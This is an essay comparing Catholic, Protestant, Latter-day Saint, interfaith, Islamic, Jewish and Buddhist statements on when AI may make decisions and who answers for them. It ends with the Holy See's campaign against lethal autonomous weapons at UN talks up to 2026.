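Four entries on such a chart would change a good deal in the benefits office. Whoever has to justify the refusal must be able to give the warehouse worker a better reason than "you scored 83". If the office can't produce a reason that mentions his income, his tax filing and the mismatch between them, nobody can justify the refusal and the office should not send the letter. The person who monitors the system would count how many refusals turn out to be wrong, and would need time to examine a sample of old files.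 Correcting the system would mean changing the cut-off or the screen as well as reopening one file. A remedy would include the missed payments and perhaps the rent arrears that resulted.

A complete chart can also be useless, for instance if the director enters her own name four times and carries on as before. Because Leo lists duties, an inspector can ask whether each named person has the means to perform theirs, but Leo does not specify how much staff time or technical access that takes.

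The duties also apply at different times. Monitoring is continuous, while justification, correction and remedy mostly follow a decision, and by then the worker may have lost his flat. The older rule, that a person must decide, was meant to stop the wrong letter before it went out. Leo does not present accountability as a replacement for that rule, and the encyclical contains both demands. An office that adopted only §105 would offer applicants a good complaints procedure instead of a careful first decision. The encyclical deals separately, in §§197–200, with lethal weapons, where a later remedy cannot help those killed.

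### Leo XIV's speeches from August to October 2026

On 21 August Leo took the argument to the International Catholic Legislators Network, a group of Catholic politicians. He told them that their task is to guide innovation wisely and not to hinder it (Holy See Press Office, 2026). He repeated his encyclical's view that technology needs strong laws, independent supervision, a public that understands the tools, and politicians who do not give up their own responsibility. The last point extends the worry about delegation to parliaments, because a legislature that lets companies decide how much checking is enough has delegated a decision of its own.

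A week later Leo addressed the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, which has studied public administration since 1930 and counts the Holy See among its members. Its work applies directly to offices like the one in the example. According to the Holy See Press Office (2026), he recalled its founding after the economic crisis and its mission of appealing to the conscience of political authorities. Gulf Coast Catholic's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Against Entrusting Human-life Decisions to Machines* reported his main point on AI, that a serious problem today is that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines". He had written in May that sensitive decisions risk being delegated, but in August he described this as already happening, though the reports give no example. The Diocese of Hallam's *Pope* reports that he also encouraged the members to help public administration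 humanise digital technologies.

His fullest statement came on 30 October, at a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life organised with the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, were among the participants. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists the points he made:

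1. The future of AI is not predetermined.
2. Machines are tools and not persons.
3. Certain decisions must never be delegated.
4. Intelligent technologies must serve the common good.
5. The ethical principles are largely known, and the world now needs institutions that can put them into practice.

Leo used the distinction between tools and persons to argue against giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, which he said risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, an article in Letters from Leo, an openly partisan newsletter that supports the pope, reads this as a warning about liability, because a company that could present its model as an actor with rights could blame the model whenever a family asked who was responsible.

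A good reply to Leo's objection to legal personhood for AI is that the law already treats companies as persons. This usually helps victims, who can sue one defendant with money instead of hunting for the employee at fault. The departments accepted this in 2025 when they asked that all legal entities stay accountable. But a company acts through directors and employees whom a court can question, and it owns assets that a court can seize. An AI system with legal personhood might have neither unless the law required its makers to fund it and speak for it, in which case the makers would still be answerable. Leo's objection is therefore strongest against personhood that would relieve the makers of liability. Most of it would not apply to a purely technical legal status that left them liable.

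In October, Leo was more specific about delegation than in the encyclical, but also narrower. He said that people must always keep "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" of any decision that bears on human life, on freedom or on the use of force. His examples were a person on a target list and a person in a border control database, either of whom may become "a mere data point". AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reduced this to a rule about life-or-death decisions, leaving out "freedom", which covers Francis's prisoner and the traveller whom a database wrongly flags. The October list omits jobs, loans and housing support, which Leo had named in May, unless "human life" includes a person's livelihood. The encyclical's warning therefore covers the warehouse worker, but the October rule probably does not.

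Leo's explanation also sets a different requirement from his heading. In the heading he says that nobody may delegate these decisions, but in the explanation he says that they must remain subject to oversight. A border system that detained people automatically while a supervisor watched and could release them would be subject to oversight, yet the system would have made the decision to detain. The Italian in Avvenire's *Perché una macchina non può decidere su una vita umana* (2026) has *controllo umano*, and *controllo* can mean either checking or being in command. The Vatican used "control" for the same noun when translating Francis into English in 2024. If Leo meant command, the heading and the explanation agree, but if he meant checking, he has allowed much more automation than the heading suggests.

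The adjectives "responsible," "informed" and "effective" are the most useful part of the sentence because they demand more than a person's presence. An official with two minutes per file may be responsible, since her name is on the letter, but she is not informed. A supervisor who sees everything but has no authority to stop the system is informed but not effective. Together, these conditions come close to what makes oversight substantive, though they do not require evidence that the overseers ever change a result.

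*Avvenire*, an Italian Catholic daily, applied the October speech to medicine on 3 November. It starts from the Book of Genesis, where God entrusts human life to human beings and makes each the keeper of the other. It argues that nothing people build can substitute for that custody. This argument is stronger than any claim about what machines fail to perceive, because a guardian who hands over a child has given up the task even if the substitute is competent. But it will persuade only those who accept the premise.

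The article's examples are less well chosen. It describes programs that select embryos for implantation by criteria that the doctor and parents have not ultimately settled case by case, and others that select patients for euthanasia. Catholic teaching forbids discarding embryos and killing patients whoever makes the choice, so these cases would be wrong even if an attentive person made every decision, and they can't show what delegation adds to the wrong. The article's example of algorithms that admit dying patients to palliative care or exclude them does isolate the question of delegation. Doctors must allocate such care somehow, so the remaining question is whether a person has considered the individual patient.

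### Principles without a test

None of these texts explains how to check whether an office has followed it. Leo asks for informed oversight without saying how informed it must be, and the departments warn against over-dependence without setting a threshold. An office trying to comply therefore can't tell from the documents whether 14 minutes per file is enough, and nothing in them prevents an office that wants to avoid complying from calling its two minutes "effective, informed and responsible".

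In his fifth point in October, Leo in effect replies that the principles are already known and that institutions, particularly international ones, are missing. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'* quotes him asking for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". On this view a pope supplies the moral reasons, and legislators and inspectors write the tests, since they know what happens in a hospital or a tax office. Any number set in an encyclical would also become outdated. In §42, the departments had already placed responsibility at every level of society under the principle of subsidiarity, the Catholic teaching that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones what the smaller can do well.

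The division of labour is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the whole complaint. Shared standards need some agreement about what to measure, and the Vatican's own texts use deciding, controlling and overseeing interchangeably. A standard based on "oversight", from the October speech, would differ from one based on "practical evaluation", from Francis. Which to use is a question of principle, so the Vatican can't leave it to the engineers.

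Leo came closest to offering a test in another remark from the same speech. He said the mechanisms exist so that decisions about developing and using AI "can be examined, challenged when necessary" and lead to remedies for any harm. Lawyers call a similar property contestability, the ability of an affected person to have a decision explained, challenged and changed. An inspector can check for it by asking how many refused applicants received a reason, how many appealed, how long they waited and how often the office reversed its decision.

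On a strict reading, however, Leo was speaking only of decisions about AI, such as the director's choice to buy the fraud program. Whether the warehouse worker may also challenge the refusal that the program produced depends on how broadly one reads "any harm caused". The encyclical's duty to remedy supports the broader reading. The narrower one would help the worker little, because a right to object to the purchase of the software would not by itself make anyone check his payslips.

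## Where evangelical, interfaith, Islamic and Jewish statements place the line

The Vatican requires that a person make the most sensitive decisions and that someone identifiable answer for them. Other religious bodies rarely stress both demands equally. American evangelicals emphasize accountability, several churches apply the demand for a human decision mainly to their own ministers, and the best-known interfaith pledge asks for responsible designers but not for a human decision. An office can automate a decision completely and still name someone to answer for it, so a body that demands only accountability can accept more automation than one that requires a human decision.

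### The evangelical statement of 2019

On 11 April 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the public-policy agency of the Southern Baptist Convention, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in Washington. Jason Thacker, the commission's creative director, developed the five-page statement with help from experts in theology, technology, law and medicine, according to Word&Way's *Evangelicals Issue Principles on Benefits, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). About 65 evangelicals initially endorsed it, including the convention's president, J. D. Greear, and the theologians Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw. Christianity Today printed most of the statement's third article in *The Gospel of AI* (2019) and disclosed that its editor in chief had signed.

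Each of the twelve articles pairs something the signers affirm with something they deny. In Article 3 they approve of letting AI "inform and aid" people's reasoning and their moral decisions, on the ground that it processes data and makes determinations well, often better than people do. They deny that humans "can or should cede our moral accountability or responsibilities" to any AI that anyone will ever build. They explain that God will judge only humans, for their own actions and for those of the tools they make.

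The affirmation is close to a definition of decision support. But the signers then rule out ceding accountability, not delegating decisions. They treat ceding it as both impossible ("can") and wrong ("should"). Even if nobody can cede accountability, the "should" has a use if it forbids people to act as though they had. A benefits director who tells the warehouse worker that "the system refused you" is acting this way, though she is still accountable for the refusal.

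A stricter reading relies on the word "responsibilities". An official's responsibilities include examining claims, so an office that hands this work to a program has arguably given up one of them. The article's last sentence, that humans alone bear "the responsibility for moral decision making", can also mean either that only humans may make moral decisions or that only humans answer for them. The accountability reading fits better, because the signers' reason concerns whom God will judge, not who is competent to choose.

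On two subjects, war and public policy, they go further. Word&Way quotes them as denying that "human agency or moral culpability in war" can pass to AI, which covers the act itself as well as the blame for it. In their article on public policy, they reject delegating to any AI, however advanced, the governing authority that God gave to human beings alone. This rule about who decides plainly covers parliaments and courts. Whether it covers a benefits office depends on whether an official who refuses a housing claim governs or merely administers. A bank that refuses a loan does not govern, so only Article 3 applies to it.

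The signers also want people to use AI to find and remove bias in human decisions. Five years later, Francis worried mainly about prejudice inside the program. Both dangers are real, and the evangelical signers have the advantage of admitting that the human decider may be prejudiced.

### Answering for a decision without making it

Suppose the benefits office removes its officials and lets the program send every refusal. The director publishes her name, agrees to lose her job if the refusals prove unjust, and sets aside money for wrongly refused applicants. She has broken a rule against delegating the decision but kept a rule against ceding accountability. A neighbouring office breaks only the second rule. Its official spends 21 minutes on each file and makes up her own mind, but her employer has promised that nobody will have to answer for a refusal that agrees with the program's score.

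Organisations often delegate decisions without giving up accountability. A ship's captain answers for a collision that happens while he is asleep and an officer is steering, and a hospital answers for its nurses. But a program, unlike a human delegate, can't share the blame. The officer can refuse a reckless order, and a court can punish him for obeying it. A program can't refuse a reckless order or be punished, so all the blame falls on whoever deployed it and whoever built it. An accountability rule therefore permits automation, but a director who had to take full responsibility for a program might well keep her officials.

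This is a real argument for the evangelical position, though it assumes that someone enforces accountability. The signers chiefly describe accountability to God, which they can say no one can cede because no one can evade it. But God's judgment of the director does not help the warehouse worker pay this month's rent. David Brenner, a lawyer and founding member of the group AI and Faith, told Christianity Today that the statement was strong in theology and weaker on practical issues, and this is an example of that weakness. Unlike Article 3, Leo XIV's four duties (to justify, monitor, correct and remedy) turn accountability into tasks that an inspector can check.

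It also leaves open whether a programmer is guilty of a refusal she could not have foreseen, made by a program that learned its own rules. If God judges people for what their tools do, she may be, but Christian ethics has usually tied guilt to what a person knew and chose. The signers could answer that she chose to release a program she couldn't predict, but they do not address the question.

### Southern Baptist texts since 2023

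Four years later, in June 2023, the Southern Baptist Convention's messengers (delegates) met in New Orleans and adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. They declared that "we alone, as distinct moral agents created by God," bear moral responsibility for developing and using these tools. A former head of the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission wrote in The Christian Post (2023) that they approved it overwhelmingly. The messengers asked leaders in government and industry to develop, regulate and use AI with care, and asked users to be honest and not to deceive others for gain. They did not name any decision that a person must make.

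Their account of human worth may explain the omission. They expected AI to take over tasks once reserved for people and to do some of them better. They could accept this calmly because they hold that people have value as bearers of God's image, "not rooted in what we do or contribute to society". A machine that outperforms every judge therefore takes nothing away from the judge's dignity. Francis had made human dignity depend on keeping a space for human control over what programs choose. But if dignity does not depend on anything people do, it cannot depend on their deciding, and a Southern Baptist who wants to keep decisions with people needs a different argument. The 2019 signers had one. They held that God entrusted dominion and stewardship of the world to humanity alone, so deciding is a duty that people may not give up, even if doing so would not lessen their worth.

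The convention's most recent text has a narrower subject and draws a much firmer line. According to Baptist Press (2026), pastors, professors and representatives of Southern Baptist organisations met on 10 April 2026 at the Tennessee offices of Lifeway Christian Resources, the convention's publisher. The resulting text, Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), was published in June, and Thacker was again the principal drafter. The statement allows ministers to "augment" their own work with AI in brainstorming, research, writing and editing, if they use it openly and check its output. But it calls relying on AI too heavily, or outsourcing the work to it, "an abdication of the responsibility God has bestowed" on them, and says AI should never replace counselling, personal discipleship or mentoring.

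This is a ban on delegation, and accountability doesn't excuse breaking it. A pastor who let a chatbot counsel a grieving widow would break it even if he read every transcript and accepted all the blame for what it told her, because the drafters see caring for her in person as the task. They describe disciple making as a practice that no one can automate for the sake of efficiency. The Vatican's 2025 note gave a similar reason for keeping treatment decisions with doctors.

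Two remarks in the Brentwood text go beyond the usual line between advising and deciding. The first is that AI systems "might leave out critical details", which describes the error the benefits official made when the program did not prompt her to look for a disability certificate. The text recommends verifying all the information a system supplies, but that won't reveal what the system left out. The second is a warning that AI tools can tell ministers things about their congregations that it is not always wise for them to know. For example, church software might study attendance and giving and flag a family as likely to be in debt. The program decides nothing and the flag may be accurate, but the warning still applies because it is about whether the minister should have the information at all. Hardly any other religious text on AI treats accurate advice as a possible harm.

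The drafters offered their principles, which are not binding on any congregation, to help churches begin conversations. They had reason to do so, since 61 per cent of American Protestant churchgoers in Lifeway's own survey said they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, while 28 per cent disagreed.

### The Latter-day Saints

Unlike the Southern Baptists, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, often called the Mormon church, has central leaders who can write rules for every congregation. Deseret News (2026), which the church owns, reports nearly 18 million members and 32,000 congregations. The church has two sets of rules on AI.

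*Principles for Church Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, commits the church to using AI "to support and not supplant" the connection between God and his children. Gerrit Gong, an apostle and member of the church's second-highest governing body, introduced the first set of principles to church employees in March 2024. The principles include a promise that people will know when they are dealing with AI. Under the heading of accountability, the church also commits to regularly testing and reviewing outputs for accuracy, truthfulness and compliance, whereas evangelical and Vatican authors mostly use accountability to mean that someone bears the blame. An auditor could ask to see the test results, although the principles do not specify who does the testing or what happens when an output fails.

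The second set, for members with church duties, went into the General Handbook on 16 December 2025. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists it in full. Members may use AI for research, editing and translation, but it cannot replace the work and spiritual guidance that go into a talk, lesson, prayer or blessing. Local leaders should not rely on AI to advise members on "medical, financial, legal, or other sensitive matters".

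Suppose a member asks the lay leader of his congregation whether to consolidate his debts. The handbook rules out consulting AI for the answer and refers the member to competent professionals, even though the leader has no power over the man's finances and can only advise him. It therefore does not accept AI merely because its role is advisory. The rule seems to be about competence and trust. A leader who passes on a program's answer gives it the authority of his office, and he probably can't tell whether it is right. That is a better reason for caution than the involvement of a machine, because it would apply equally to a leader who passed on a relative's advice.

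Speaking more broadly and in his own name, Gong told a conference on AI ethics in Athens on 26 May 2026 that humanity will not reach its potential until "we, and not any technology, take responsibility to chart our best future". *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith in an AI future* (Church News, 2026) found broad agreement between the speech and Leo XIV's encyclical, published the day before, though Church News is the church's own paper and had an interest in finding agreement. Gong's sentence is about humanity's direction, while the encyclical also deals with particular decisions about loans, jobs and public services.

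### Churches that have said less about deciding

The World Council of Churches, a fellowship of Protestant, Orthodox and Anglican churches, has a rule about decisions, but wrote it for weapons. In a 2026 address to Religions for Peace, an international interfaith organisation, its general secretary, Jerry Pillay, said that autonomous systems should never have ultimate authority over life and death (World Council of Churches, 2026). He asked that people keep oversight, meaning the ability to intervene at any stage, understand what the system can and cannot do, and remain accountable.

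The second role would also be useful outside war. If the benefits official understood that her program looks only for fraud, she would know that a score of 6 does not measure whether an applicant is owed more, and she might turn to page four. On accountability, Pillay names manufacturers, programmers, commanders, operators and governments, and asks for laws to assign responsibility among them, but he does not rank them. For AI in general, the council has asked mostly for regulation. In 2023 its central committee urged churches to press their governments for "regulatory regimes and accountability frameworks", according to the World Council of Churches.

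The General Synod, the Church of England's national assembly, approached the subject through employment. In February 2024 it overwhelmingly approved a motion from the Diocese of Oxford that affirmed the dignity and value of purposeful work, paid or unpaid (Church of England, 2024). The motion sets no rule for when a person must decide, but it is relevant to the official who clicks through 210 files a day, because her work may no longer have much purpose.

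Other churches are at an earlier stage. British Methodists set up a working party after a group of churches in Cambridge raised the matter in 2024, and it presented the Methodist Church's *Artificial Intelligence Report* (2026) to their 2026 conference. Canadian Anglicans had no policy by the middle of 2026. *Task force to consider church AI policy* (Frankling, 2026) describes a resolution of 14 June that asked for a working group to draft the terms of a task force, which would then establish "guiding virtues". Virtues may stay useful longer than rules about particular software, but an official with a backlog would find them hard to apply.

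### The Rome Call and its signings

The Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics on 28 February 2020, with Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' food agency and an Italian government minister among the first to sign. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes the three requirements they agreed on for progress in AI: it must include every human being and discriminate against no one, have the good of humankind at heart, and be mindful of the complexity of the ecosystem. The Call also sets six principles for the systems themselves.

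- Transparency: AI systems must be explainable.
- Inclusion: designers must take everyone's needs into account.
- Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly.
- Impartiality: systems must not create or follow bias.
- Reliability: systems must work reliably.
- Security and privacy: systems must be secure and protect their users' privacy.

None of the Call's six principles requires a person to make a decision. A benefits office could refuse claims without involving any official and still keep the pledge, provided that the program was explainable, fair, reliable and secure and that its owners behaved responsibly. The signatories also ask for a duty to explain the logic by which algorithms reach decisions, so they expect algorithms to make some. The Call therefore falls on the accountability side of the line, although its principle of responsibility is vaguer than Article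 3 of the evangelical statement, because people can act responsibly without having to answer for the result.

This is defensible, because a software company controls what it builds and can promise that the product is explainable, but has much less control over whether a benefits office gives its officials 14 minutes or two. A pledge for companies may therefore have to be about systems, with a separate rule for the institutions that buy them. The Academy also promotes what the Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti calls algorethics, which would build human judgment into the design. This goes further than the six principles.

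Companies have continued to join the Call, including the chip maker Qualcomm. According to Qualcomm's announcement, carried by TelecomDrive, Pope Francis established the RenAIssance Foundation in 2021 to support reflection on new technologies and to spread the Call. Those aims do not include checking whether signatories follow it.

On 10 January 2023, Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call at the Vatican. Among the signatories were Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, whose president is the jurist Abdallah bin Bayyah. In July 2024, leaders of Buddhist, Hindu and other religious communities signed it in Hiroshima, which the organisers chose as a reminder of what unrestrained technology can do. These signings gave the Call a reach that no Catholic document has. But the new signatories joined a text that others had already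 written, so their signatures show support for its six principles and little about what their own traditions hold on machines that decide.

### The Joint Statement of 2025

The Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence, which also comes from Rome, is easy to confuse with the Rome Call. The statement cites the Rome Call but does not replace it, though one National Association of Evangelicals page calls the statement itself the Rome Call. Christian and Jewish leaders signed it on 22 October 2025, the date given by Deseret News (2025), at a meeting that the American Security Foundation organised. The foundation also drew up the statement, according to a press release from the Ethics and Public Policy Center (2025), whose president signed the statement. Other signers included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, the Israeli writer Micah Goodman and Rabbi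 David Bashevkin.

The signers want AI to be "secure, safe, ethical, and under human control", and they mostly mean control over the technology as a whole. They would forbid building superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks) until people agree that it is safe and controllable and the public wants it. A society could meet these conditions and still let programs decide every housing claim.

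One sentence comes closer to describing the benefits office. The signers complain that "authoritative AI systems are subordinating human judgment and agency", which is roughly what happens when an official stops opening the folder because the screen already shows "refuse". They treat this as a fault in the systems, and their remedies follow from that. The principles they adopted concern accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, human dignity and the common good. When they reaffirmed these in Athens in May 2026, they also launched an initiative called Moral Compass, which the National Association of Evangelicals says will develop tools to assess how well AI systems fit ethical and religious values. Such tools might show that a program is accurate and respectful, but they could not show that its users have stopped thinking, because that depends on how the office uses it. A more accurate program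 may even make users more likely to stop thinking, since they have less reason to check it.

### Islamic, Jewish and Buddhist approaches

Islamic scholars first met the question in their own work of issuing fatwas. Because a fatwa does not bind the person who asked for it, a program that answered religious questions would, by the usual test, only support a decision. Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, nevertheless ruled in 2023 that Muslims may not follow an AI system's answer as religious guidance. The ruling fits the fourteenth-century jurist Ibn al-Qayyim's description of muftis, the scholars who issue fatwas, as people who sign on God's behalf and so must be fit to answer to him. As with the Latter-day Saint leaders, the advice itself carries an authority that a machine cannot hold. The ruling does not settle whether a state may automate a benefits decision, which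 is not a religious one.

Deseret News reported that Doran Katz, a dean at the Jewish educational institution Tikvah, told the Athens meeting that no one should expect Latter-day Saint-style centralisation in Israel or Judaism. Reform rabbis have, however, produced their own guidelines. In the Conservative movement, a 2019 responsum by Rabbi Daniel Nevins considered whether Jews are liable for what autonomous machines do on their behalf, and whether such machines may make life-or-death decisions.

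The Jewish law of agency addresses the first question. A person may appoint an agent, whose acts then count as his own. But if the agent commits a wrong on instructions, the sender is generally not liable, because the agent should have obeyed God instead. The Talmud (Bava Metzia) records two opinions on when this exception applies. One sage limits it to agents who are themselves bound by the commandment, and another to agents who are free to refuse. A program is neither bound by the commandment nor free to refuse, so by this reasoning the benefits director could not escape liability by blaming her software, as she might by blaming an employee who followed a wrongful instruction. A rabbi could object that software is a tool and not an agent, but that would hardly help the director, who would then have acted directly.

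The argument reaches a conclusion close to Article 3 of the evangelical statement without relying on the Last Judgment. It also shares Article 3's limit, because it establishes who is liable but does not forbid that person to automate.

Buddhist bodies have contributed mainly through joint statements. In 2021 Soka Gakkai International, a lay Buddhist movement that began in Japan, joined the World Council of Churches and a Catholic peace group in an appeal against fully autonomous weapons (Ekklesia, 2021). The appeal rests on the "inalienable dignity of the human person", a phrase that is not specific to Buddhism. A more distinctively Buddhist argument would start from intention. In an early discourse the Buddha identifies karma, the action that shapes a person's future, with intention. A program that intends nothing would then make no karma, and the moral weight of a refusal would lie with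 the people whose intentions set it in motion, even an official who intends only to clear her backlog.

### The documents side by side

| Document | What AI may do | What people may never let it do | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Francis, G7 address, 2024 | Make technical choices | Take the decision from people; choose to kill | People, without further detail |
| Vatican, *Antiqua et nova*, 2025 | Assist human judgment | Decide how to treat patients | Makers, managers, overseers and users, each at their stage |
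| Leo XIV, *Magnifica humanitas*, 2026 | Serve as a tool that people guide | Select who is worthy while nobody bears responsibility | Those who must justify, monitor, correct and remedy |
| Evangelical statement, 2019 | Inform and aid moral decisions; expose human bias | Take over accountability, governing authority or agency in war | Humans alone, before God |
| Southern Baptist Convention, resolution, 2023 | Perform human tasks, sometimes better than people | No rule on decisions | Those who develop and use it |
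| Lifeway Christian Resources, *Brentwood Statement*, 2026 | Augment a minister's own work | Replace counselling, discipleship or mentoring | The minister, before God and others |
| The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, rules of 2024 and 2025 | Help with research, editing and translation | Replace inspiration or personal effort | The church, by testing outputs |
| World Council of Churches, general secretary, 2026 | Serve medicine, care and the environment | Hold ultimate authority over life and death | Makers, commanders, operators or governments |
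| Rome Call, 2020 | Anything that respects its six principles | Discriminate against anyone | Those who design and deploy it |
| Joint Statement, 2025 | Serve people as a tool | Escape human control | Companies, governments and people of faith, in general terms |

The strictest rules in the third column mostly concern killing and work in which a personal relationship is part of what people need, such as treating the sick or counselling a church member. Housing, credit and employment get weaker protection. Outside the Vatican, only the evangelical ban on delegating governing authority could require an official to decide the warehouse worker's claim, and only if running a benefits office counts as governing. If the worker applied to a private landlord who used the same program, Article 3 and the Rome Call would allow an automatic refusal, as long as someone accepted responsibility.

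The bodies also differ on whether an algorithm's advice is safe. Most treat it as safe, but the Latter-day Saints and Nahdlatul Ulama do not when the adviser speaks with religious authority, and the Brentwood drafters do not when the advice exposes what a congregant has chosen to keep private. Their cases suggest that limiting an algorithm to advice is a poor safeguard when the person receiving the advice is likely to defer to it.

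The non-Catholic texts offer little on sign-off without scrutiny. Francis wrote "de facto" and Leo "in practice" because they had noticed that a person can have formal authority over a decision without actually making it. The Brentwood warning against overreliance and the Joint Statement's complaint about subordinated judgment come closest to addressing this problem, but neither explains how an outsider could recognise it. An official who accepted every recommended refusal, and was ready to answer to God for each, would satisfy Article 3.

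None of these bodies says what a person should do when she disagrees with a program that is probably right. The 2019 signers admit that AI often makes better determinations than people, and the Southern Baptist messengers expect it to surpass human ability in some tasks. Suppose the program's refusals are correct 95 times in 100 and an official's 85 times. If the official overrules the program on a hunch, she has exercised the judgment that religious writers want to protect, and she has probably wronged someone.

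## The Holy See's case against machines deciding to kill

The Holy See is the pope's government, which signs treaties and sends ambassadors much as a state does. Since 2013 its diplomats have told other governments that a machine must not decide to kill a human being, however well it picks its targets. For weapons, the Holy See thus rejects the argument that a program should be allowed to decide if it makes fewer mistakes than a person, an argument that seems strongest where a mistake can kill someone.

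The Holy See has made this case mainly in Geneva, at meetings on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members add a protocol for each kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers. The Holy See is one of the 128 members, and because members decide by consensus, it formally has as much power there as the United States. At the UN General Assembly it is an observer without a vote.

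The talks concern autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. The person who launches such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if the pilot chooses the target and fires.

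### From "involvement" to a treaty

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi represented the Holy See in Geneva when the convention's members discussed lethal autonomous weapons. *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013) treats the two technologies as distinct but related. The following May, he told a first meeting of experts that "meaningful human involvement is absolutely essential" in decisions about life and death, according to Vatican Radio's *Vatican official voices opposition to automated weapons systems* (2014). He also said that governments had given the experts a mandate only to discuss.

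Requiring only that a person be involved is a weak standard, because the benefits official who clicks through 210 files a day is involved in every refusal. Over the next decade the Holy See came to ask for a binding law and a clearer account of what the person involved has to do.

In November 2018 Tomasi's successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, urged "a responsible attitude of prevention", Catholic Online reported. By the convention's sixth review conference in December 2021, the Holy See wanted a legally binding instrument and was disappointed at how little the group of governmental experts had done to start negotiating one, according to Zengarini's *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021). The Holy See submitted a working paper to that conference, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, and in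 the same year proposed an international organisation for AI.

The Vatican's foreign minister, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, asked the General Assembly in September 2023 for a pause long enough to negotiate an agreement (*Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules*, The Star, 2023). Archbishop Ettore Balestrero repeated both requests in Geneva in August 2024, calling for a binding ban and, until states agreed on one, an immediate moratorium on developing and using the weapons (Di Bussolo, *Svatý stolec*, 2024). He welcomed the references to appropriate control and human judgment in the experts' draft text but asked for a clearer, shared understanding of both terms. He had good reason, since governments that disagree about much else can all accept "control" if each may define it.

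Other religious groups have also objected. In 2014 the Dutch peace organisation PAX collected signatures from more than 70 religious leaders in support of a ban, and Buddhist, Protestant and Catholic groups made the joint appeal of 2021. In 2023 Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups called for "urgent united action against killer robots", according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). These appeals make it harder to dismiss the objection as exclusively Catholic, though they add few new arguments.

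### How states have responded

Most governments agree with the Holy See that there should be rules on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2023 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted its first resolution on them by 164 votes to 5, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly voted 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions in December 2024, and 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions in December 2025. On 29 October 2026 the committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, and those abstaining included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*.

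The vote totals have hardly changed, but the United States was not among the three states that voted no in 2024. Such a resolution is not binding, and the states most able to build the weapons are over-represented among those that oppose it or abstain.

The day after the committee's vote, Leo XIV asked the governments about to meet in Geneva to take concrete measures to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons (El Diario de Sonora, *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales*, 2026). The convention's seventh review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States had suggested five years of work on a non-binding text.

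Talks on autonomous weapons ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who said the path to a binding instrument "is still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which guards the laws of war, called the outcome a missed opportunity.

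After thirteen years, the Holy See has neither the treaty nor the moratorium. The convention works by consensus, so every government the Holy See is trying to persuade has a formal veto, as does the Holy See itself. Some observers and former officers now want a separate process outside the convention. Campaigners took that route to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The resulting treaty is strong, but several major military powers, including the United States, Russia and China, never joined it.

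### Why a machine may not decide

The Holy See's diplomats mainly argue that killing requires a moral judgment about a particular situation and the people in it. The laws of war already demand such judgments. An attacker must tell fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a mortar crew beside an apartment block. Software can estimate how many residents the strike would kill, but it can't judge whether that number is excessive under the laws of war unless somebody has already decided how many deaths destroying the crew would justify. The judge with a risk score of 30 faced a similar problem. The Holy See said in August 2021 that such rules call for "interpretation, good faith, and prudential judgment", as quoted in Ecumenical News' *Vatican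 speaks out in 'killer robots' debate at UN*. The Holy See's paper for the 2026 conference makes the same point about proportionality.

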